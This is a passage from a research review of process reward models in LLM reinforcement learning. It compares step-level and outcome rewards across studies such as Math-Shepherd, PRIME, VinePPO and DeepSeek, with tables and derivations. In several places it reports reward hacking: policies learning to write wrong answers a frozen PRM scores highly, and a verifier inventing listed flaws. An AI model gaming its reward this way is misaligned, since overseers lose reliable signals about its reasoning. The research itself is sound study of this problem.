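| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.6 | 42.1 | – |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8 | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 43.6 | – |

The restrictions helped wherever a team tested them. In PROF's comparison, the policy trained with the blended reward wrote longer, more repetitive solutions and scored lower than ordinary GRPO in all three cases. In VeriGate, the gate seems to matter more than how the method uses the scores. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a cruder reward, the product of a solution's step scores. Training with it gave an average of 10.0% when it replaced the outcome reward and 26.7% when they applied it only to groups with no correct answer.

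The gains over the outcome reward are mostly between 1.6 and 4 points, and some depend on favorable choices about how to report results. PROF's figures are for the better of its two versions, and with the Llama policy the other version did worse than GRPO. PROGRS gained on three test sets with the larger policy but lost 9 points on AMC 2023. VeriGate's absolute gains are 3.0 and 1.6 points. Its published gains of about 20% and 12% average the relative changes on each test set, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on AMC counts as an 84% gain.

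PRMs also increase the compute needed for training. Ye and colleagues still found an advantage of almost 2 points at equal estimated compute. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues counted only the solutions and text the policy generated. This left out the compute used by the PRM, which had 7 billion parameters, was much larger than the policy, and scored every solution.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the training PRM's scores with those of a second PRM. On hard problems, the policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under Qwen's PRM, which had supplied its rewards, but only 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies solved under 2% of the problems, so the first had mostly learned to write answers that Qwen's PRM scores highly. Its high-scoring wrong answers tended to be longer and have more steps. A frozen PRM can't adapt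 to such habits, which is one reason to update it as the policy changes.

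## Keeping step scores valid as the trained model changes

Researchers usually train a PRM before reinforcement learning begins, on solutions and labels that reflect the models at that time. As the policy changes during training, the PRM's scores can become less accurate, even if they were accurate at first.

### How step scores go out of date

Rollout labels depend on the completer's ability. Suppose a geometry problem can be solved with either coordinates or similar triangles. Early in training, the policy reaches the right answer 50% of the time after a coordinate step and 20% of the time after a similar-triangles step. Later, these rates are 60% and 90%. A PRM trained on the early rollouts still scores the coordinate step higher, which steers the policy away from similar triangles even though that route now works better.

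New rollouts would fix that ranking, but they could also be worse evidence that a step is correct, because a stronger policy corrects more of the mistakes in the steps it continues from. Human labels avoid both problems because they don't depend on which model finishes the solution.

A PRM's accuracy also depends on the solutions it was trained on, whatever the source of its labels. If training teaches the policy to backtrack or skip routine algebra, the PRM has to score text unlike its training data. Math-Shepherd suggests that such a mismatch may explain why its PRM beat one trained on PRM800K at choosing among LLaMA models' solutions to MATH problems, since GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions. Math-Shepherd's dataset was also four times larger, so the difference in style may not be the main cause. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K later did well on ProcessBench, whose solutions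 come from twelve other models, so a PRM can still work on solutions in an unfamiliar style.

### Math-Shepherd before and after training

Math-Shepherd used its PRM as the reward for training Mistral-7B. With one solution per problem, the policy's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM supplied the reward. Math-Shepherd then used the reward models to choose among 256 solutions per problem, generated by the policy before and after training with the PRM. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using 500 problems for MATH.

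| Selection method | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH, before | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.9 | 87.4 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| ORM | 86.2 | 87.6 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| PRM | 87.1 | 88.4 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Vote weighted by ORM | 86.6 | 89.0 | 38.0 | 43.1 |
| Vote weighted by PRM | 86.3 | 89.1 | 38.3 | 43.5 |

On MATH, the PRM went from 2.2 points ahead of majority voting to 1.2 points behind. On GSM8K, its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Math-Shepherd concludes that the original reward model wasn't good enough to supervise the stronger policy, and suggests repeating the process with a new reward model.

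Reward hacking probably isn't the full explanation. The ORM wasn't used to train this policy, yet it also fell behind majority voting on MATH. Both reward models had learned from the same older solutions. The PRM finished only six problems out of 500 behind, so the evidence that it lost its lead is stronger than the evidence that it became worse than majority voting. Its scores were still useful for weighting votes.

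The team found a similar pattern when the reward model and the policy differed in size. A 70-billion-parameter reward model greatly improved the choice among a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model did worse than majority voting on a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions. Small reward models also became less accurate as the number of candidate solutions grew, even when the policy was the same size. A PRM that is adequate at the start of training may therefore become inadequate as the policy improves.

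### Measuring progress with a separate prover

One response is to choose more carefully which model generates the rollouts used to label steps. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call this model the prover. They reward each step according to its advantage, which is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. A PRM that predicts this difference is called a process advantage verifier (PAV).

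Scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of success separates the step's effect from how promising the solution already was. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. A PRM that scores value gives the first step a higher score, even though that step made success less likely. A PAV gives the two steps −0.05 and +0.20.

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a step combines the policy's own results with the prover's assessment:

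effective reward = Q(policy) + α × A(prover)

Q is the chance of reaching the right answer after the step, A is the advantage, and α is the weight of the second term. If the prover is the policy itself, the second term on average only makes the same update larger, because training on final answers already makes a step more probable in proportion to how much it improves the policy's own chance of success.

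A very strong prover is uninformative because it succeeds from almost any step. In the baker problem, it reaches the right answer about as often after the faulty subtraction as after the correct one, so both steps have an advantage near zero. A very weak prover is also uninformative because it fails after both. To get provers of intermediate strength, Setlur and colleagues let the policy make K attempts and keep a right answer if there is one. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, which is also the probability of a hard label of 1.

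The table applies the formula to two invented steps. The policy succeeds 5% of the time from one and 20% of the time from the other. The first row assumes a separate model that is a fiftieth as likely to succeed as the policy.

| Prover | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker model | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Policy, 1 attempt | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
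| Policy, best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Policy, best of 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Policy, best of 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

When PAVs guided a search in the team's experiments, best of 4 also worked better than best of 2 or best of 32. According to their theory, the prover also must not rank steps in nearly the opposite order from the policy, because the two parts of the reward would then conflict.

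A useful prover can be weaker than the policy. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter policies. Compared with outcome rewards alone, PAV rewards raised accuracy by over 6% and needed only a sixth to a fifth as many training samples.

The policies overtook their provers within a few updates, but the fixed PAVs continued to help. Old rollouts can therefore remain useful as long as they still distinguish the policy's better steps from its worse ones. Setlur and colleagues expect updating the prover to help further but didn't test this, and they call the choice of provers for a changing policy an open question.

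### Fresh rollouts from the current policy

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, avoid outdated labels by producing new ones throughout training. Their starting point is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm in which a second neural network, the value network, estimates the chance of success at each point. VinePPO replaces that network with rollouts:

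1. The current policy writes a solution.
2. At each step boundary, the same policy receives the text so far and writes nine rollouts.
3. The share of rollouts that reach the right answer estimates the value at that point.
4. The difference between neighboring values is the advantage of the step between them, and every token in the step gets that advantage.

This is soft labeling with a completer that is always up to date. The rollouts are used only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them directly.

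Nine rollouts give a noisy estimate, but the errors don't favor either direction, so they tend to average out over many solutions. A value network's errors may not average out, because it can make the same mistake repeatedly.

To compare VinePPO with the value network, the team ran 256 rollouts from each of many steps and treated the results as the true values. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, while the value network started much lower and reached 65%. The team also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and tested whether each method could identify the best one. The value network did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution, where the text was less like its training data, while VinePPO's shrank.

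VinePPO solved more problems than PPO on both GSM8K and MATH. It pursues the same goal as PPO but estimates each step's contribution more accurately. This result does not contradict the argument that the policy's own advantages add nothing to an outcome reward, because that argument assumes exact values and describes the average update. Setlur and colleagues expect a well-chosen separate prover to help more, but they base this on theory and a toy problem rather than a direct comparison with VinePPO.

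### Deriving token scores from final answers

The implicit PRM makes updating easier by removing the need for step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy is trainable and assigns probability p(y) to a solution y. The other is a frozen reference model that assigns p₀(y). The reward for the whole solution is

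r(y) = β × log(p(y) ÷ p₀(y))

where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. The team trains the first copy as an ORM. It converts r(y) into a probability that the final answer is right, using 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−r(y))), and applies the usual classification loss.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the reward splits into one score per token:

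rₜ = β × log(p(yₜ | earlier text) ÷ p₀(yₜ | earlier text))

In the baker problem, suppose the reference model gives the wrong token "25" a probability of 0.10 after "60 − 45 =", and training lowers this to 0.01. The token's score is 0.05 × log(0.01/0.10), or −0.115. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

These scores also have an interpretation as changes in value. Let x be the text so far and z a possible continuation. If the reference model writes the continuations, the average of exp(r ÷ β) over them is

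Σ p₀(z | x) × [p(x) × p(z | x)] ÷ [p₀(x) × p₀(z | x)]

= (p(x) ÷ p₀(x)) × Σ p(z | x)

= p(x) ÷ p₀(x)

The last line follows because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the sum of the token scores so far. This sum is therefore a kind of average of the final rewards that the reference model could reach from x, computed without sampling any rollouts. Each new token's score is the change in this average, which makes it an advantage.

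The average gives extra weight to high rewards. It approaches the ordinary mean when β is large, like a soft label, and the maximum when β is small, like a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the two should be more accurate than either. That doesn't follow in general, since the true value may be closer to the mean or the maximum than to the value in between.

The derivation also holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the token scores are consistent with the model's own rewards for complete solutions, but those rewards may be wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for a whole solution, while users rely on the scores of its parts. Moving credit from one token to another leaves that solution's loss unchanged. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports that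 EurusPRM-Stage1, an implicit PRM, scored only 31.2 on ProcessBench, and this mismatch may be one reason.

### PRIME's online updates

An implicit PRM needs only solutions and their outcomes, which reinforcement learning produces anyway. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use this to update the PRM alongside the policy. In their method, PRIME, the policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one model. Each training step then works as follows:

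1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers.
2. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The PRM scores every token in the remaining solutions.
4. The PRM trains on these solutions and their outcomes.
5. The policy trains on the token scores and outcomes together, with each solution compared against the others for the same problem.

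At first, the PRM and the reference model are identical, so every token scores zero. The PRM learns entirely from the policy's own solutions.

After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. With three other training algorithms, the gain was 1.7 to 3.6 points.

To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues also ran EurusPRM, which they had trained in advance on about 500,000 extra examples, both frozen and updated. The frozen PRM was at first highly accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed. The updated PRM became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better. The PRM with no advance training did best of all. The team suggests that it benefited from starting as the same model as the policy and being trained only on that policy's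 solutions.

These accuracies concern final answers, so they show that updating keeps the PRM good at predicting outcomes, but not whether it identifies which steps are wrong.

PRM size mattered little. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. Math-Shepherd's small reward models had given larger policies poor guidance, but those reward models were not updated. Regular updates may make up for a PRM's smaller size, although PRIME's answer checks also limit the damage from a poor PRM.

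PRIME still keeps one part fixed, the reference model, whose ability determines what the token scores measure. In PRIME's experiments, using the current policy as the reference instead gave similar results. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also uses the most recent policy as the reference and extends the approach to AI agents.

### The cost of staying current

Relabeling with rollouts takes the most computation. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. The Athena team's labeling took 20 days on eight GPUs. PRIME's longest main run, 592 steps, would take less than five days on eight GPUs at its published speed. A team could relabel fewer solutions, but it would have to do so again whenever the policy had changed enough.

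| Approach | Extra work during training | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling and retraining a PRM | About 80 rollouts per ten-step solution at each refresh | 38.8 times the computation of training an ORM |
| VinePPO | Nine rollouts per step, in every iteration | Iterations up to 2 times (7B policy) or 5 times (1.1B) as long as PPO's |
| PRIME | One PRM update per training step | Training steps 28% longer than with outcome rewards alone |
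| Fixed PAV | Scoring only | All labeling takes place before training |

VinePPO's iterations are slower than PPO's, but it needs fewer of them. It matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller policy and two thirds of the time with the larger one. It also doesn't need PPO's value network, which takes 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. Using nine rollouts instead of one or three made each iteration slower but shortened training overall.

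The 28% overhead for PRIME comes from the published timings of 680.3 seconds per step for PRIME and 530.7 for the outcome-only run, although the paper's text gives 24%. PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only run in 40% as many steps, so it took about half as long. When solutions are long, generating them takes up more of the total time, and the overhead falls to about 18%.

Cui and colleagues also ran PRIME and VinePPO on the same hardware with a 1.1-billion-parameter policy. PRIME took 1.22 hours for 96 training steps, and VinePPO took 13.94 hours. Their final accuracies on 500 MATH problems were 18.8% and 18.4%, a difference of two problems, so the large difference in time is the more important result. However, Cui and colleagues developed PRIME, and they tested only one small model in this comparison.

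### Signs of staleness in training logs

The most direct check is to give the PRM new solutions from the current policy and measure how often it scores a right solution above a wrong one. In the PRIME experiment, this rate fell steadily for the frozen PRM. It also helps to compare the PRM with majority voting on the same solutions, since Math-Shepherd's PRM lost its lead over majority voting on MATH while its policy was still improving. If the PRM's reward rises while the share of right answers stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the PRM, which is a later and more serious sign.

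Some common measurements can miss the problem, including explained variance, which is the share of the variation in results that the value estimates account for. In the VinePPO study, the PPO value networks had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates good estimates. But a network can score well by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't identify the best of five next steps. Running many rollouts from a small random sample of steps would reveal this weakness.

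With a PAV, it helps to track how much the prover's advantages vary across the current policy's steps. If nearly all the advantages are close to zero, the prover has become too strong or too weak to guide training.

A plateau in accuracy is weaker evidence that the PRM is out of date. When Cui and colleagues started PRIME from a base model, without first training it on worked solutions, accuracy leveled off after about 50 training steps even though the PRM was up to date. They suspect that the policy's responses had become too similar to one another.

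ProcessBench can't reveal staleness either. Its solutions are fixed, so a frozen PRM gets the same score however much the policy changes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate PRMs by their effect on the policies trained with them. This would catch some failures that a fixed benchmark misses, but each test requires a training run.

Updating the PRM also carries a risk. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators trained together may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. PRIME's answer checks provide an independent standard for outcomes, but not for steps. To check whether the step scores are still accurate, a team needs people or an independent judge to mark the steps in a sample of the policy's latest solutions.

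## Whether process rewards beat outcome rewards

A team with known answers can train a policy without step scores, so a PRM is worth building only if it achieves more than a simple answer check.

### Denser credit against exact checks

The main argument for process rewards is better credit assignment. An outcome reward penalizes the valid steps in a failed solution and reinforces the invalid steps in one that reaches the right answer by luck. Accurate step scores can distinguish valid steps from invalid ones, and can rank attempts even when they all fail. Denser feedback can also speed up learning, as it did with PAVs and PRIME.

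Outcome rewards are exact. A program that compares two numbers can't give extra credit for a confident tone, needs no step labels and doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. Repeated sampling also recovers much of the credit for individual steps that a single outcome doesn't provide. Suppose a sound step leads to the right answer 60% of the time and a flawed alternative does so 20% of the time. If the policy tries each once, only the sound step leads to the right answer 48% of the time, only the flawed one does 8% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Over many samples, training still moves the policy toward the sound step.

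On this view, accurate step scores speed up training but don't change its final result. The exception is flawed reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer. More sampling can't correct it, because the outcome reward never penalizes it.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
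2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale.
3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

The team found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It also cautioned that its failed attempts don't prove PRMs can't work. The discussion includes no scores, so readers can't tell how good the PRM was or how close it came to succeeding.

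The second reason has held up best, given the error rates later studies found in rollout labels. The first matters less for implicit PRMs, which score individual tokens. The third is too strong, because several later methods kept training stable by capping the step scores or overriding them with the known answer. Reward hacking also occurs without step scores. When the DeepSeek team trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell.

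DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with outcome rewards alone, and its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90% during training. But the team's early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models became repetitive as their responses grew longer. A later run of about 10,000 updates on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model succeeded, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024. R1-Zero's success therefore doesn't show that outcome rewards are enough for every small model.

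### Scoring whole proofs instead of steps

Rewarding final answers doesn't work for proofs, because the reasoning itself is the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) returns to rewarding the reasoning, but scores the whole proof rather than each step. A verifier model reads the proof, lists any problems and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

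The team first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems it listed. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy.

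The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. If both follow the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its own analysis)

If a proof deserves a score of 0, the policy gets no reward for rating it perfect but can get 0.24 for explaining the flaw and rating it 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1, so the policy gets the most reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

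As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new labels. The team had the verifier analyze each proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

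This approach avoids the problem of defining a step, but it still requires retraining a learned reward model, which DeepSeek had counted against PRMs. The team accepted that drawback where no exact check was available. Shao and colleagues didn't test a step-level reward on the same proofs, so their success supports judging the reasoning but doesn't show whether rewarding each step separately would help or hurt.

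### Math-Shepherd's comparison with an ORM

Math-Shepherd compared two versions of PPO training, one with a reward after every step and one with a single ORM score at the end. The table gives accuracy when the policy always chooses its most probable next token.

| Policy | Test set | Before (%) | ORM reward (%) | PRM reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
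| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Both reward models started from Mistral-7B, and both policies trained on the same questions. The PRM did better in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. On MATH, the gaps equal about 40 and 85 of the 5,000 problems, and the paper gives no range across repeated runs.

The PRM was compared with an ORM, which only estimates whether an answer is right, although a program could have checked answers against those supplied with the training questions. The results therefore favor the PRM over another learned reward, but they don't show that step scores beat an exact check. The two methods also used unequal amounts of compute, since the PRM's labels required millions of rollouts and the ORM's required none.

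Later experiments with automatically trained PRMs did include exact checks, with mixed results. Gao and colleagues gained less than one point from adding corrected step scores, while PRIME gained about four.

### Two controlled studies from 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used an exact check for the outcome reward. They trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with the same settings each time and changing only the reward. For the process reward, a program compared the model's intermediate calculations with those in GSM8K's human-written solutions and returned the share that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The mixed rewards combined the two:

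R = λ × (process reward) + (1 − λ) × (outcome reward)

The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test questions, but its other columns cover 45 questions. A trace is valid if its reasoning contains no contradictions or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid traces (%) | Steps matching the reference (%) | Deviation from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1 | 56 | 79 | 3.0 |
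| Outcome only (λ = 0) | 53.8 | 40 | 77 | 3.6 |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.3 | – | – | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.4 | – | – | – |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.1 | 60 | 84 | 3.5 |
| Process only (λ = 1) | 63.7 | 22 | 64 | 6.5 |

Process-only training beat outcome-only training by ten points. According to the abstract, it also produced more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's table shows the reverse on both counts. About 10 of the 45 process-only traces were valid, compared with 18 for outcome-only training. With so few traces, that difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim. The process-only model also matched the fewest reference steps, even though it was rewarded for the share of steps that matched. This casts doubt on either the small sample or the way the team measured matches.

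The ten-point accuracy gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but each figure comes from a single training run. Adding a 10% share of process reward lowered accuracy by more than four points, while larger shares raised it. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted. The drop could also mean that results vary by several points from run to run, which would make the ten-point gap less certain too.

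The process reward also used more information, because human-written solutions supplied every intermediate number. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the final answer, so "process only" still rewarded right answers. The study is good evidence that a detailed reference solution helps a very small model learn arithmetic word problems. It doesn't test rollout or judge labels, which are needed when no such solution exists.

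Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, had exact labels for the reasoning as well. Their program generated logic puzzles, such as working out who has a chess piece after a series of sales, loans and exchanges, together with the correct reasoning. A 107-million-parameter model received

R = 0.8 × P + 0.2 × A if the answer is right, and 0 otherwise

where A is 1 for a right answer and P is 1 only if the entire chain of reasoning matches. A right answer earns 1 with correct reasoning and 0.2 without it.

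Zhu and colleagues chose the 80% process share after varying it, then kept it fixed while comparing training data, so their main comparisons can't measure how much the process reward added. They also count a solution as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer match, a standard that favors rewarding the reasoning. Because P is a single judgment of the whole chain, this reward is no denser than an outcome reward. Like DeepSeek's proof scores, it discourages lucky answers but doesn't identify which step failed. The team didn't test partial credit or a process reward for wrong answers.

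### When outcomes contain enough information

Theory can separate what final results could teach in principle from what current algorithms manage to learn. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner with a fixed collection of n solutions, each with only a total reward. Their method looks for a step-reward function r whose values add up to the observed totals, by minimizing

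Σ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H − total reward)²

over all the solutions, where H is the number of steps. The learner can then use r as if someone had supplied step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting a policy's average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M ÷ δ) ÷ n)

Here M is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures coverage. C is the largest ratio, over all possible states and steps, of how often the new policy takes a given step from a given state to how often the policy that produced the data did so.

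For a given error, the required n grows with H³ × C, which is what it means for outcome supervision to be no harder "up to polynomial factors". These factors can still be large in practice, since doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data even if C stays the same.

C may grow with the number of choices. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten particular choices, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to make all ten. In a game where different moves lead to the same position, C can be as low as 2, because reaching that position doesn't require particular earlier choices. A language model's state is normally the entire text so far, so reaching the last step requires every earlier choice, and C is 1,024. Applied literally to text, the guarantee can weaken exponentially with length.

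The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards. This assumption fails for the face-mask solution, which has a bad step and a perfect outcome. The result is about learning to get high outcomes, which can differ from learning to reason correctly.

### Advantages are safer than values

Jia and colleagues also prove that any policy's advantages can serve as process rewards without changing which policy is best, while its values can mislead. For text with a reward only at the end, the reason is a telescoping sum. If V₀ is the chance of success before the first step and Vₜ is the chance after step t, the advantages add up to

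(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (outcome − V_{H−1}) = outcome − V₀

V₀ is the same for every solution to a problem, so total advantage ranks solutions exactly as the outcome does. Summing the values, like summing raw PRM scores, favors longer solutions, so a long incorrect solution can rank above a short correct one.

This supports using the differences between rollout labels, as PAVs and VinePPO do. It also limits the benefit of such rewards, because exact advantages can speed up learning but do not change the goal.

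### When the signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long solutions. The model treats texts with the same meaning as one state and assumes that each further step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, what remains of step t at the end is proportional to η^(H−t). Beyond a certain distance from the end, the number of samples needed to judge a step grows exponentially. Emadi's numerical examples follow the simplified formula

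critical horizon = log(n × Δ²) ÷ log(1/η)

where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 samples and Δ² = 0.2, the horizon is 47 steps if η is 0.85 and 72 if it is 0.90. Doubling the samples adds only about four steps in the first case. Running several rollouts in parallel helps little if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number is worth no more than five independent ones.

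The two theories are compatible. Jia and colleagues' guarantee is useful when C is moderate, and according to Emadi, long reasoning falls outside that case because C grows exponentially with the number of steps. Jia and colleagues also study a different question, how well a learner can predict a policy's overall reward, while Emadi studies whether it can tell if a particular early step was valid.

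An early mistake can be very hard to detect but reduce accuracy only slightly. If the chance of success is 52% after a sound step and 50% after a flawed one, telling them apart reliably takes about 10,000 rollouts from each, but choosing the flawed step lowers the chance of success by only two percentage points. Mistakes are hardest to detect when later steps can make up for them. Over a long solution, though, many small losses can add up.

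This limit also applies to rollout labels, because all their information comes from final answers. Rollout labeling concentrates the samples on one step, but each rollout still has to run to the end. A judge model or a person can add information by reading the step itself.

Emadi applies the theory to PPO's value networks, arguing that they fail on early steps because outcomes contain almost no information about those steps. In the VinePPO measurements, however, the value network's errors grew toward the end of a solution, where the signal should be strongest, so the network probably failed for other reasons as well.

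Emadi doesn't favor simply adding up step rewards either. A policy that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps, but only 37% of its solutions are free of errors. Emadi suggests starting with a sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually moving to a reward that requires every step to be right.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects new data as it goes. They prove that outcome feedback is enough under a similar coverage condition, but they also construct a two-step problem in which it needs exponentially more samples than step feedback. The difficulty there comes from d, the number of unknown quantities in the reward function, rather than from the number of steps. Doubling d roughly squares the minimum number of samples with outcome feedback but only quadruples the known requirement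 with step feedback.

### Learning to check steps without step labels

Outcome training can also produce a model that judges steps well. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training relied heavily on outcome rewards, to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The models scored 83.5 and 83.7, compared with 78.3 for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. Both models reason at length before answering, while the PRM scores steps directly, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of extra computation.

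In a second, more direct experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with outcome rewards and tested it during training. Its ProcessBench score rose with its accuracy, and on GSM8K and MATH the score rose sharply within the first 80 training steps. Some of that early rise may come from the model learning to give a usable verdict at all, since training started from a base model.

DeepSeek-R1 also judged solutions more accurately when it could solve the problem itself, getting 82% right compared with 69% when it couldn't. Harder problems would make both solving and judging more difficult, so this doesn't prove that one ability causes the other.

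A PRM added little to these models at test time. With 64 solutions per problem, using Qwen's largest PRM gave the same accuracy as majority voting for both models on all three contest sets. When each model judged its own solutions, it got one or two more problems right on some sets. On hard problems, the models approved far too many wrong solutions. For one problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, though only two were correct.

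These results show that a team may not need step labels to get a good checker. Feng and colleagues never trained a policy with process rewards, so the results don't show that such rewards are useless in training. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws, so the ability to check steps may not carry over from calculations to proofs.

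TIPS trains a model specifically to judge solutions, rewarding it only for its verdict on the final outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on just 3,200 solutions scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, beating every trained PRM in the paper's comparison.

### What a fair comparison would need

PROF kept its advantage at equal estimated compute, so it comes fairly close to a compute-matched test with automatic labels. But Ye and colleagues started with a ready-made PRM and used it only to select training examples.

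A stricter test would train two copies of the same policy on the same problems, using an exact answer check for both. One copy would also receive step scores from an automatically labeled PRM. The other would get extra computation for generating more solutions or training longer, equal to the amount used to label the data, train the PRM and score every solution.

Labeling could account for most of the total compute. Math-Shepherd's dataset took an estimated 30 million rollouts. Outcome-based training that samples eight solutions to each of 20,000 problems could make nearly 190 passes with that many solutions, or over 90 if a rollout counts as half a solution. A PRM can serve several training runs, though, so the comparison should include results both with and without the labeling compute.

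Each version would need several runs and equal tuning effort, because many of the published gains are only one to four points. Independent readers should also check the reasoning in a sample of solutions with correct answers, since one of the main reasons for using process rewards is to get sound reasoning, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

A third copy of the policy could be trained on the PRM's average score for each solution, spread evenly over its steps. If it learned as well as the copy trained on separate step scores, the benefit would come from having a second score for the whole solution rather than from identifying which steps were wrong.

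## Whether automatic labels still give humans oversight of the reasoning

Researchers rewarded steps to improve accuracy, but they also hoped to keep people in control of how a model reasons by rewarding only reasoning that people approve of. When a completer or a judge model labels the steps instead of people, this safety argument needs to be rechecked for each source of labels.

### The case for supervising the process

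The argument comes from *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022) by Ought, a research organization that works on using AI for reasoning. Ought contrasts process-based systems, which are built from steps that people understand and supervise directly, with outcome-based systems, which are trained as a whole on final results. Its example of a process-based system is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen earlier copies succeed.

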